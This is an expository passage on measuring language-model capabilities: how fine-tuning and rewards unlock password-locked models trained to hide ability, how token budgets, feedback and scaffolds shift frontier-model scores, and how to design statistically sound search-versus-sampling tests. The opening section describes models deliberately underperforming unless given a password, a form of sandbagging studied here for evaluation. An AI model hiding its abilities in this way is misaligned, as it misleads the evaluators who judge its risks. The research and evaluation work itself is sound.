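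The strong models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weak model they imitated usually had 1 billion. The tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long responses. One worked solution can't teach a model to solve thousands of different math problems, so this recovery is good evidence that the ability was already there. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains little information. Explanations of code mistakes improved quickly but never reached the level seen with the password.

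Demonstrations from one area of math also restored performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden level. An evaluator who has only mediocre demonstrations may therefore underestimate a strong model.

When Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations, they relied on rewards for correct answers. One method ran for 50 rounds, and in each round the model wrote 640 solutions and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability for code and for explaining mistakes. It worked much worse for math, because the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few correct solutions to reward. When the locked model produced random tokens instead, the method failed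 completely.

Repeated sampling would also fail to reveal what a password-locked model can do. If the model produces random text without the password, its pass@k would be near zero at any practical k, even though it would solve many of the problems with the password. Pass@k can therefore understate a model's ability, and it can also overstate it when the model guesses correctly.

The experiment doesn't compare fine-tuning with prompting. The password is itself a prompt that recovers everything, but only for someone who knows it. The researchers made no special effort to protect the models against clever prompts, so they considered the models unsuitable for testing prompting methods.

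An artificial lock can show that an elicitation method fails. If a method can't recover an ability known to be present, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in an ordinary model. Success is less informative, because the lock may be unusually easy to undo. The strong behavior came from training specifically for the task, which probably made it easier to recover. A simple password rule may also be unlike whatever hides abilities in ordinary models. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterward.

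### Unreliable ability and supplied ability

These experiments support distinguishing an ability that is present but unreliable from a result that depends on something outside the model. An ability is present but unreliable if a generic prompt, a change in sampling or a few demonstrations make the model reason correctly on new problems. None of these provides the solutions, so they can only help the model use what it has already learned. The gains from lower temperature on MATH-500 fit this description, as do some of the gains from reinforcement learning.

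Training can also supply an ability, and the amount of information in the training helps indicate whether it did. One demonstration contains too little to teach algebra, but thousands of solutions from a stronger model can teach new methods. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the reward for each response carries little information, but thousands of rewarded attempts can build a skill that no prompt would have produced.

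Tools and checkers add help from outside the model. In the Game of 24, an oracle checker identified which of GPT-4's equations was correct, and in Thought of Search, an ordinary program did the searching. Both systems can solve puzzles, but their scores shouldn't be used to forecast what the model can do without the checker or the program.

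## Evaluations of frontier models: how budget and scaffold move the score

A safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network has good reason to allow an extensive search. An attacker can run the model many times and use the success or failure of each attempt as an oracle checker, so a test that allows one short attempt may badly underestimate the danger. Someone comparing two models, or predicting how well one will serve ordinary users, needs a fixed budget. A comparison is only fair if both models get the same number of tokens and attempts, and most users ask once or twice and can't check the answer.

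*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a token budget of 2 million but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase could take the model past a threshold used in risk assessments.

An attacker might do even better by splitting the larger budget into 25 runs of 2 million tokens, unless the model solves the same few tasks every time. An evaluator therefore has to test both long runs and repeated runs.

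### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

AISI researchers did both in June 2026. The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covered three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Both developers have since released stronger models.

All six models used the same simple scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It could run code on the software and math benchmarks but had no tools on the other two. The researchers changed three things from a typical test:

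- They raised the token budget, which covered input as well as output.
- When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the program replaced the earlier part with a summary by the model.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the program invited it to refine the answer or try a different approach.

A run could also end early if a second model judged the last three or more submissions equivalent. Each model made five runs per task with feedback on its answers and five without.

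The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the usual level in published tests to the study's own limit. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 |
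| FrontierMath | expert-level math | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | medical advice | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 |

The other two benchmarks test hacking, and McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier results for both. Ten models attempted a set of 71 short challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. The models always received feedback.

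Gains were small on the two software benchmarks because published tests sometimes already use very large budgets. They were also small on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, although the scaffold or the grading could also be responsible. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it rests on 12 public problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

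A score that is still rising at the budget limit is a lower bound on what the model could do with more compute. Scores were still rising at that limit for all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the hacking challenges.

Larger budgets also affect comparisons between model generations. On the six benchmarks with more than one task, newer models solved more tasks, and on all but HealthBench they solved them more reliably. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. Stopping every model early can hide much of a newer model's advantage, even though the budgets are equal.

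### Repeated submissions and the answer key

In the runs without feedback, the program confirmed only that the model's answer had been saved. With feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it reported the points instead. The next table shows the gain from the first submission to the best result over the whole run.

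| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

On HLE, the models' first submissions were correct about 24% of the time both with and without feedback. Later submissions raised accuracy to about 33% without feedback and almost 50% with it. Feedback also made a statistically significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

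HLE tests knowledge, and a person who needs the answer to such a question has no answer key to provide feedback. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't work through the options, but some of the remaining questions may have few plausible answers. With feedback, it took 13 submissions to reach 90% of the total gain. The 25.2 points therefore probably include some lucky guesses as well as better reasoning after a failure. They consider feedback most realistic for tasks where a checker already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof.

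The 9.3-point gain without feedback also depends on an answer key. The model never learns whether it was right, but the grader credits the run if any submission was correct, even one the model later abandoned. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

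Scores on SWE-Bench Pro reportedly did not drop, because models that found a correct answer kept it. This must refer to the last submission, since counting only the first would remove the 12.7-point gain in the table. A small pilot suggested that a model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among its submissions. The last or selected answer is the right one to score for predicting ordinary use. The higher figure better represents an attacker who can test every submission.

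### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same token limit, using runs from both feedback conditions. The ten-run scores are pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeds, so matching them in practice would require a checker to identify the successful run.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs took the lead |
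|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M tokens |

Splitting the budget into ten short runs helped most on the two benchmarks where a model can answer quickly without tools. On the other three, a short run often ended before the model had made enough progress, so ten runs scored higher than one only at very large budgets. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

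The two large gains probably overstate the benefit, because equal token limits don't guarantee equal token use. At least 95% of HLE runs ended before they exhausted their budget, usually because the model kept repeating itself, so a single run rarely used its full 5 million tokens and ten runs could use far more than one.

HealthBench also has a grading problem. A score of 0.38 or more counted as a success in this comparison, but the differences between the grading model's scores and those of two stronger judges had a standard deviation of 0.24. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because scores are too high about as often as they are too low. That is reasonable for an average, but pass@10 takes the best of ten runs, so it favors scores that are too high. An answer that deserves 0.2 would pass 23% of the time, and if the errors were independent, there would be a 92% chance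 that at least one of ten such answers passed. The errors tended to cluster on the same tasks, so the real effect is smaller, but it could still explain part of the 28-point gain.

### Time horizons at two budgets

Evaluators often summarize a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) uses the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's short hacking tasks, this horizon was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

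The budget matters because long tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. This minimum scaled with the time a human would need, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long required roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

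A forecaster who overlooks a change in budget could mistake its effect for progress. An increase in the horizon from 2 hours to 14 is almost three doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, so the larger budget alone looks like about 13 months of progress.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, with a doubling about every three months instead of every five. Although newer models improved on average, they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

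The same post reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, while the study by McFadyen and colleagues reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points. The results differ because the starting budgets differ. AISI's post measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The study starts from the top of the usual range, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and most of the improvement had already happened by then.

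### The same questions in three scaffolds

The AISI researchers changed the budget and kept the scaffold the same, while *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared different scaffolds, none of them a tree search. One was ReAct, a single loop of reasoning and acting. Another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out in a fresh prompt.

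The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each had three attempts at each of 53 easier and 86 harder GAIA questions. Changing the scaffold had the largest effect on Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

That 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a technical fault. In the main analysis, which counts failed runs as wrong answers, the gap was 14 points. The fault mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds, so counting those runs as wrong lowers their scores unfairly. But excluding the runs may inflate their scores, because the fault occurred when a model tried to fetch a web page, and questions that require this may be harder than average. The true gap could be anywhere between the two figures.

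The scaffold's structure may explain only part of the benefit over ReAct, because the tools differed as well. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Those two scaffolds gave Opus almost the same estimated benefit, as one would expect if the tools were responsible for much of it.

Comparing the two scaffolds that have identical tools is a cleaner test of structure. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0% with the simpler scaffold, which plans first, and 75.2% with the one that uses a planner, actor and rater. Structure alone can therefore change the score by about 11 points.

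The study also disabled the models' built-in reasoning because its cost was hard to predict. A planning step may help less when a model already plans in its own reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. The results didn't support the original hypothesis that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At the harder level, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the weaker Claude models did.

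### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A scaffold can also lower a score by making the model lose what it has learned. ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses two setups. The standard setup is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features each developer built for its own model. For OpenAI's models, it also preserves their hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

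| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the GPT-6.2 Astra scores from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The GPT-5.6 Sol scores come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and cover only the public games. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from a semi-private set, so the GPT-5.6 Sol row isn't directly comparable with them.

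OpenAI found that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again before every action. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems tripled the score and cut output tokens by a factor of six.

Extra compute can't explain GPT-6 Astra's higher scores in the adapted setup either. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model's best run cost about $26,000 in the standard setup and $19,000 in the adapted one. The adapted setup was cheaper at every level of reasoning effort. The level also made little difference to its scores, which ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup.

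The adapted setup only lets the model keep its own reasoning and a condensed record of the game. In Tree of Thoughts, the program made many more calls and supplied prompts for one particular puzzle. The adapted setup's score is therefore a better guide than the standard score, which understates what GPT-6 Astra can do in these games.

ARC Prize still has a good reason to publish results from both setups. The standard one lets people compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and the adapted one measures how well a model works with the features designed for it.

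ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run code. The model built map readers, search algorithms and a maze solver for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players had no such help.

### Expressing a scaffold's effect as training compute

Percentage-point gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the increase in training compute that would improve the score as much as a scaffold, tool or other enhancement does.

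Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement. If a model without it would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for this benchmark as five times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often give only lower bounds. For example, in published results on the HumanEval programming problems, GPT-3.5 with the tree-search agent LATS beat GPT-4 with basic prompting. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

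This bound depends on the baseline. When Kapoor and colleagues later tested LATS with GPT-3.5, it scored well below a single call to a newer version of GPT-4. The gain also doesn't account for inference compute, and LATS needed about 80 times as much as a single answer.

Davidson and colleagues had too little data to estimate the gain from Tree of Thoughts, but they estimated that it uses more than 100 times the inference compute of one chain of thought. In the Game of 24, the search visited about 70 states and made around four calls for each, although each call was shorter than a full solution.

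Their method gives a lower bound on the gain from the tree for that one puzzle, using the scores Yao and colleagues published for both models. GPT-3.5 solved 19% with the tree, and GPT-4 solved 7.3% with direct prompting. If GPT-4 took ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, the gain from the tree is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

Calculating an exact figure shows the limits of the measure. With direct prompting, GPT-3.5 solved 6% of the puzzles, and GPT-4, with ten times the training compute, solved only 1.3 points more. If each further tenfold increase added the same, GPT-4 would need about 51 of them to reach the tree's 74% with direct prompting. That figure is absurd, and it reflects larger models' small improvement at answering this puzzle directly more than it reflects the power of the search. Davidson and colleagues warn of this problem. They also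 note that most enhancements help with a narrower range of tasks than extra training does, so a gain of 10 on one benchmark doesn't make a scaffold as valuable as a tenfold larger training run.

### What evaluators recommend

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and adding one typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many people could therefore improve a model after its release in ways its developer didn't test. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

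METR, which publishes time horizons for software tasks, handles the same uncertainty by treating its figures as reasonable lower bounds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less effort on the rest. Differences between models in METR's results may therefore partly reflect how much tuning each one received.

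McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve over a wide range of budgets. Comparisons between model generations should use the same protocol and budget range for every model. The low end of the curve also matters for safety, because it shows what someone with little money could do. They also ask evaluators to state how many submissions they allowed, what feedback the model received, and how they divided compute between long runs and repeated runs.

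Published results often omit token and submission limits. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues checked for the seven benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't state how many submissions a model could make. Readers of those results can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the test stopped too soon.

Evaluators also need to decide when to stop. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the earlier hacking tests, proposes using the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because very short runs almost never succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already failed. Stopping at the lowest point minimizes the cost of a success, but an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability may need to go further, since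 AISI found that about 8% of its tasks required between 10 and 50 million tokens.

Such tests are still affordable for a well-funded evaluator. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs of each of its 71 hacking challenges would cost about $3,550 per model.

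## How to design a test that separates search gains from model ability

A test can show what a tree search adds only if it changes one thing at a time. In the Game of 24 runs by Wang and colleagues, the 57-point gap between the tree and a hundred chains reflected changes in both structure and selector, because selection used a majority vote for the chains and the evaluator for the tree. A test with six conditions can separate these two effects.

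### The procedure

1. Write down the claim and the one comparison that will test it.
2. Choose a budget measure and a limit. Total tokens, including input and every evaluation call, is a sensible default for research.
3. Choose the prompts and search settings on problems that won't appear in the test, because tuning on the test problems inflates the winner's score.
4. Give every method the same tools, the same final selector and the same grader.
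5. Run every condition on the same problems and save every response.
6. Repeat the test at several budgets and plot a curve for each method.

The first step matters because similar claims need different evidence. "This system solves 44% of the problems" requires one test condition, "a tree beats sampling at the same cost" requires two, and "the model can do this alone" requires a test without the search. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they develop or run a test. A written plan also helps readers see where the test departed from it. The plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* specified the same tools for all three scaffolds, but one ran with its default tools, which the paper lists as a deviation.

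For the third step, NAAIMES recommends recording every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results. For the fourth, it recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders, but it allows prompts to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do.

The curves in the last step take less compute to produce for sampling than for a tree. To test a smaller sampling budget, you can reuse the first few saved samples and have the model choose among them again. A tree usually needs new runs, because a smaller budget calls for a different depth or breadth.

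### Six conditions

The scores below are invented. They describe a test with 200 problems, in which every condition except the first has the same token limit.

| Condition | How it works | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The model writes one chain of thought | 30% |
| Samples, model chooses | The model writes independent chains and picks one answer | 38% |
| Samples, oracle chooses | The same chains count as a success if any answer is correct | 52% |
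| Tree, random pruning | The program keeps partial solutions at random, and the model picks a final answer | 40% |
| Tree, model prunes | The model rates partial solutions and picks a final answer | 44% |
| Tree, oracle chooses | The finished answers from the previous condition count as a success if any is correct | 58% |

The three conditions in which the model picks a final answer all use the same prompt for that choice. The two oracle conditions need no new model calls, since the program only checks saved answers. The last condition requires the tree to return several finished answers.

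The oracle must not receive partial solutions, because on a small puzzle it would do much of the solving. It should not restart the search when every answer fails, unless sampling is also allowed to continue until an answer passes.

Random pruning saves the tokens that the model would have used for ratings. A researcher can leave those tokens unused, which isolates the effect of the ratings, or use them for more proposals, which tests whether the ratings were a better use of the tokens. The invented 40% is based on the second option, which keeps the budgets equal.

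### What each comparison measures

| Comparison | Gap in points | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| One answer and samples, model chooses | 8 | The gain from more attempts without a tree |
| Samples, model and oracle choosing | 14 | Correct answers that the model wrote but didn't pick |
| Samples and randomly pruned tree, model chooses in both | 2 | The effect of branching at each step without guidance |
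| Tree, random and model pruning | 4 | Whether the ratings were worth their tokens |
| Samples and model-pruned tree, model chooses in both | 6 | The full advantage of the tree at this budget |
| Samples and model-pruned tree, oracle chooses in both | 6 | Whether the tree reaches a correct answer to more problems |
| Model-pruned tree, model and oracle choosing | 14 | Correct answers that the tree reached but the model didn't pick |

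The table omits the comparison people usually quote, between the model-pruned tree and a single answer. The tree scores 14 points higher, which is a fair measure of the whole system's gain. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of the tree, because the system also makes more attempts, and sampling alone accounts for 8 of the 14 points.

Several other comparisons are invalid for the same reason. The tree with an oracle leads the samples without one by 20 points, but the two differ in both structure and selector. The 18-point gap between the randomly pruned tree and the tree with an oracle combines the effects of pruning and the selector.

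The opposite mistake is to compare a tree without an oracle to samples with one, which makes the tree look bad. The model-pruned tree is 8 points behind in this comparison, even though it leads in both fair ones. The comparison is informative only if the tree wins. An oracle can't lower the tree's score, so a tree that wins without one would lead by at least as much with one. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4's tree won this comparison on the Game of 24.

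### Comparing two methods problem by problem

The tree's 6-point lead over sampling could still be chance. Because both methods attempted the same problems, a researcher can count where they differed.

| | Sampling right | Sampling wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tree right | 60 | 28 |
| Tree wrong | 16 | 96 |

Only the 28 problems that the tree alone solved and the 16 that sampling alone solved affect the difference in scores, which is 12 out of 200, or 6 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one method's score from the other's on each problem and calculating the standard error of those differences. With b problems solved only by the first method, c solved only by the second and n in total, this is very nearly

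SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √(28 + 16 − 12²/200) / 200, or about 3.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 6-point difference, from about −0.4 to 12.4 points. It includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that the tree's structure helped.

An unpaired calculation, which treats the two scores as coming from different sets of problems, would give a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from −3.6 to 15.6. Pairing narrows the interval because many problems are easy for both methods or hard for both. For the 14-point lead over a single answer, even the unpaired interval is above zero, from 4.6 to 23.4.

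*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for estimating the paired error when a publication reports only total scores. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. Here the estimate would be 3.5 points. The rule comes from comparisons between models, so it may be less accurate for two methods that use the same model.

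The formula relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that intervals of this kind for a single model's score on 100 questions contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. They recommend Bayesian intervals for small paired tests. In this example, an exact test of the 28 to 16 split against an even split gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the conclusion stays the same.

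The tree may still be useful even if the result is inconclusive. With a flat prior, a simple Bayesian calculation gives a 96% probability that the tree is better than sampling. That might be enough for someone choosing between two methods of equal cost, but it is weak support for a published claim, especially if the researcher also tried other comparisons.

A researcher can claim that two methods are equally good only if the interval for their difference lies entirely within a margin chosen beforehand. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such margins and a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check whether the analysis produces a false difference. If the margin in the invented example were 3 points either way, an interval reaching 12.4 would be much too wide to show that the methods were equally good.

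### How many problems and runs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of problems needed. To detect a true difference of δ 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the per-problem differences. In the example V is 0.216, so detecting a 6-point difference takes about 470 problems. With 200, the test would find it only 45% of the time, and it could reliably detect only differences of 9 points or more.

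Tran and Kiela's results show how much a larger test helps. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 124 only with a single call and 72 only with the sequential design. The single call scored 4.4 points higher, a smaller gap than in the invented example, but the paired interval runs from 2.1 to 6.7 points. The paper reports an interval of 32.4% to 34.6% for the single call's score of 33.1%. Uncertainty from the choice of questions alone should make that interval more than twice as wide, so the published intervals seem to leave it out.

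Repeating each run can also help. Wang distinguishes noise due to the choice of test questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the second kind, which was usually the larger one in paired comparisons between models. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two typical models had to differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to be significant. Averaging over many runs lowered that to 2 to 4 points.

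If 60% of the variance in the invented example came from differences between runs, five full runs of each method would narrow the interval to between about 1.4 and 10.6 points, assuming the gap stayed at 6 points. The interval may narrow less in practice, because a choice among many samples is probably already more stable than a single answer. Only a complete new search counts as a repetition, since the branches of one tree aren't independent.

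The analysis should first average the runs for each problem, because treating 1,000 results on 200 problems as 1,000 separate problems would make the error look too small. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* avoided this with a bootstrap that repeatedly drew a random set of questions, took all attempts at each one, and used the same set for every scaffold. Related problems, such as several questions about one passage, should also be treated as a group. Miller found that doing so tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test.

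Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers is a bad substitute for more runs, because it changes the behavior under test. Miller shows that it can also turn random variation in the answers, which more runs would average out, into differences between questions that remain however many runs are averaged.

Comparing six conditions also creates many chances for a false positive. If there were no real differences and the seven comparisons in the earlier table were independent, at least one would look significant 30% of the time. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of this problem, and the others need a stricter threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models with a single regression that accounts for each question's difficulty. Software such as *evalci*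 (2026) can do the paired, grouped and multiple-comparison calculations.

Official guidance is moving toward similar methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, introduced draft US guidance on choosing objectives, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. A second NIST document, AI 800-3, applied regressions of this general type to 22 models and found that the regressions often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

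### When equal conditions are hard to arrange

Some methods stop before they reach the token limit. For example, a tree search with a 20,000-token limit might stop at the first answer its evaluator rates highly and use 8,000 tokens on average. The researcher should then compare its score with the sampling curve at 8,000 tokens, not 20,000. This comparison can still favor the tree search, which may use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones. Sampling can use a similar rule, such as stopping once one answer has a clear lead. If either method uses the answer key to decide when to stop, the researcher should report its score with the oracle conditions.

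Other limits can end a run early. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns or time may make a score seem to level off when extra compute would still help. They allowed 90 minutes for each model call and repeated any run that reached this limit, so that slow responses didn't count as failures.

With a commercial model, the provider could generate several lines of reasoning inside one call and return only the best. The "one answer" condition would then include a search whose samples the researcher couldn't count. Price and elapsed time give only a rough indication of this hidden work. The safest approach is to describe the baseline as one call to the service and repeat the main comparison on an open-weight model, where the researcher can count every token. A provider may also change the service during the test, so the researcher should alternate between conditions instead of finishing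 one before starting the next.

Reasoning models often leave much of their budget unused, which makes a single call look weaker than it could be. Tran and Kiela tried to correct this by prompting models for several interpretations, with mixed results. On MuSiQue with a 10,000-token limit, the prompt nearly doubled Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported thinking and raised its accuracy from 33.8% to 36.9%, but it lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 27.1% to 24.8%. On FRAMES with a 500-token limit, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 60.0% to 45.0%. Researchers therefore need to choose the baseline prompt separately for each model and budget.

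The inventors of a method spend more time improving it than improving its rivals. Wang and colleagues rewrote ToT's evaluation prompt for GPT-3.5 and got much better results than with the original. A sampling baseline should get the same effort, including a similar number of trial prompts and the same worked examples where they fit. If the tree's prompts contain advice about the task, the baseline's prompt should contain it too. Otherwise the test may measure the value of that advice rather than of the search.

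Some tasks, such as writing an essay, have no checker. The researcher then can't run the two oracle conditions, and so can't tell whether a method failed to produce a good answer or failed to choose it. The other four conditions still work if graders don't know which method produced each answer. NAAIMES recommends checking any automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample. The grader should also be a different model from the search's evaluator, because otherwise the search could gain points by finding answers that exploit errors the two share.

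The paired formula also works for preferences. In Yao and colleagues' creative-writing task, readers preferred ToT to CoT by 41 to 21, which the formula converts to a lead of 20 points, with an interval from about 5 to 35. That lead is unlikely to be chance, but the test had no matched sampling condition, so extra attempts could have caused it rather than the tree.

### What to report and how to word it

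A report of such a test should include:

- the model version, the dates of the runs and the reasoning settings
- the budget limit, what it counts, and how much of it each method used on average
- the prompts, the search settings, and the number of versions tried for each method
- the tools, the final selector, and every use of an answer key, including for stopping
- the number of problems, how the researcher chose them, and any groups of related problems
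- the score of every condition at every budget
- failed or interrupted runs and how the score counts them
- for the main comparison, the number of problems that both methods, only one or neither solved, along with the difference and its interval

The four counts in the last item fit on one line and let a reader redo the paired test. The treatment of failed runs can matter just as much, as it did in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*.

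The next table suggests wording for possible results. The scores come from the invented example.

| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Model-pruned tree 44%, one answer 30% | "The search system solved 14 points more than a single answer, using more compute." |
| Model-pruned tree 44%, matched samples 38%, interval includes zero | "The tree scored 6 points higher at the same budget, but the difference could be chance." |
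| The same comparison, if the interval were above zero | "The tree beat sampling on problems of this kind at this budget." |
| The same comparison, if the interval were within a margin set in advance | "The tree and sampling performed about equally well." |
| Samples with an oracle 52% | "At least one sampled answer was correct for 52% of the problems, but a user would need a checker to find it." |
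| Random and model pruning too close to tell apart | "The test found no clear benefit from the model's ratings." |
| Tree's score still rising at the largest budget | "The system solved at least this share, and a larger budget might raise it." |

The 58% score measures the model, the tree and the oracle together, so none of these results supports reporting it as the model's score. The model scores 30% with a single answer, although that may understate its ability if it would have solved more of the problems with a better prompt or a longer response.
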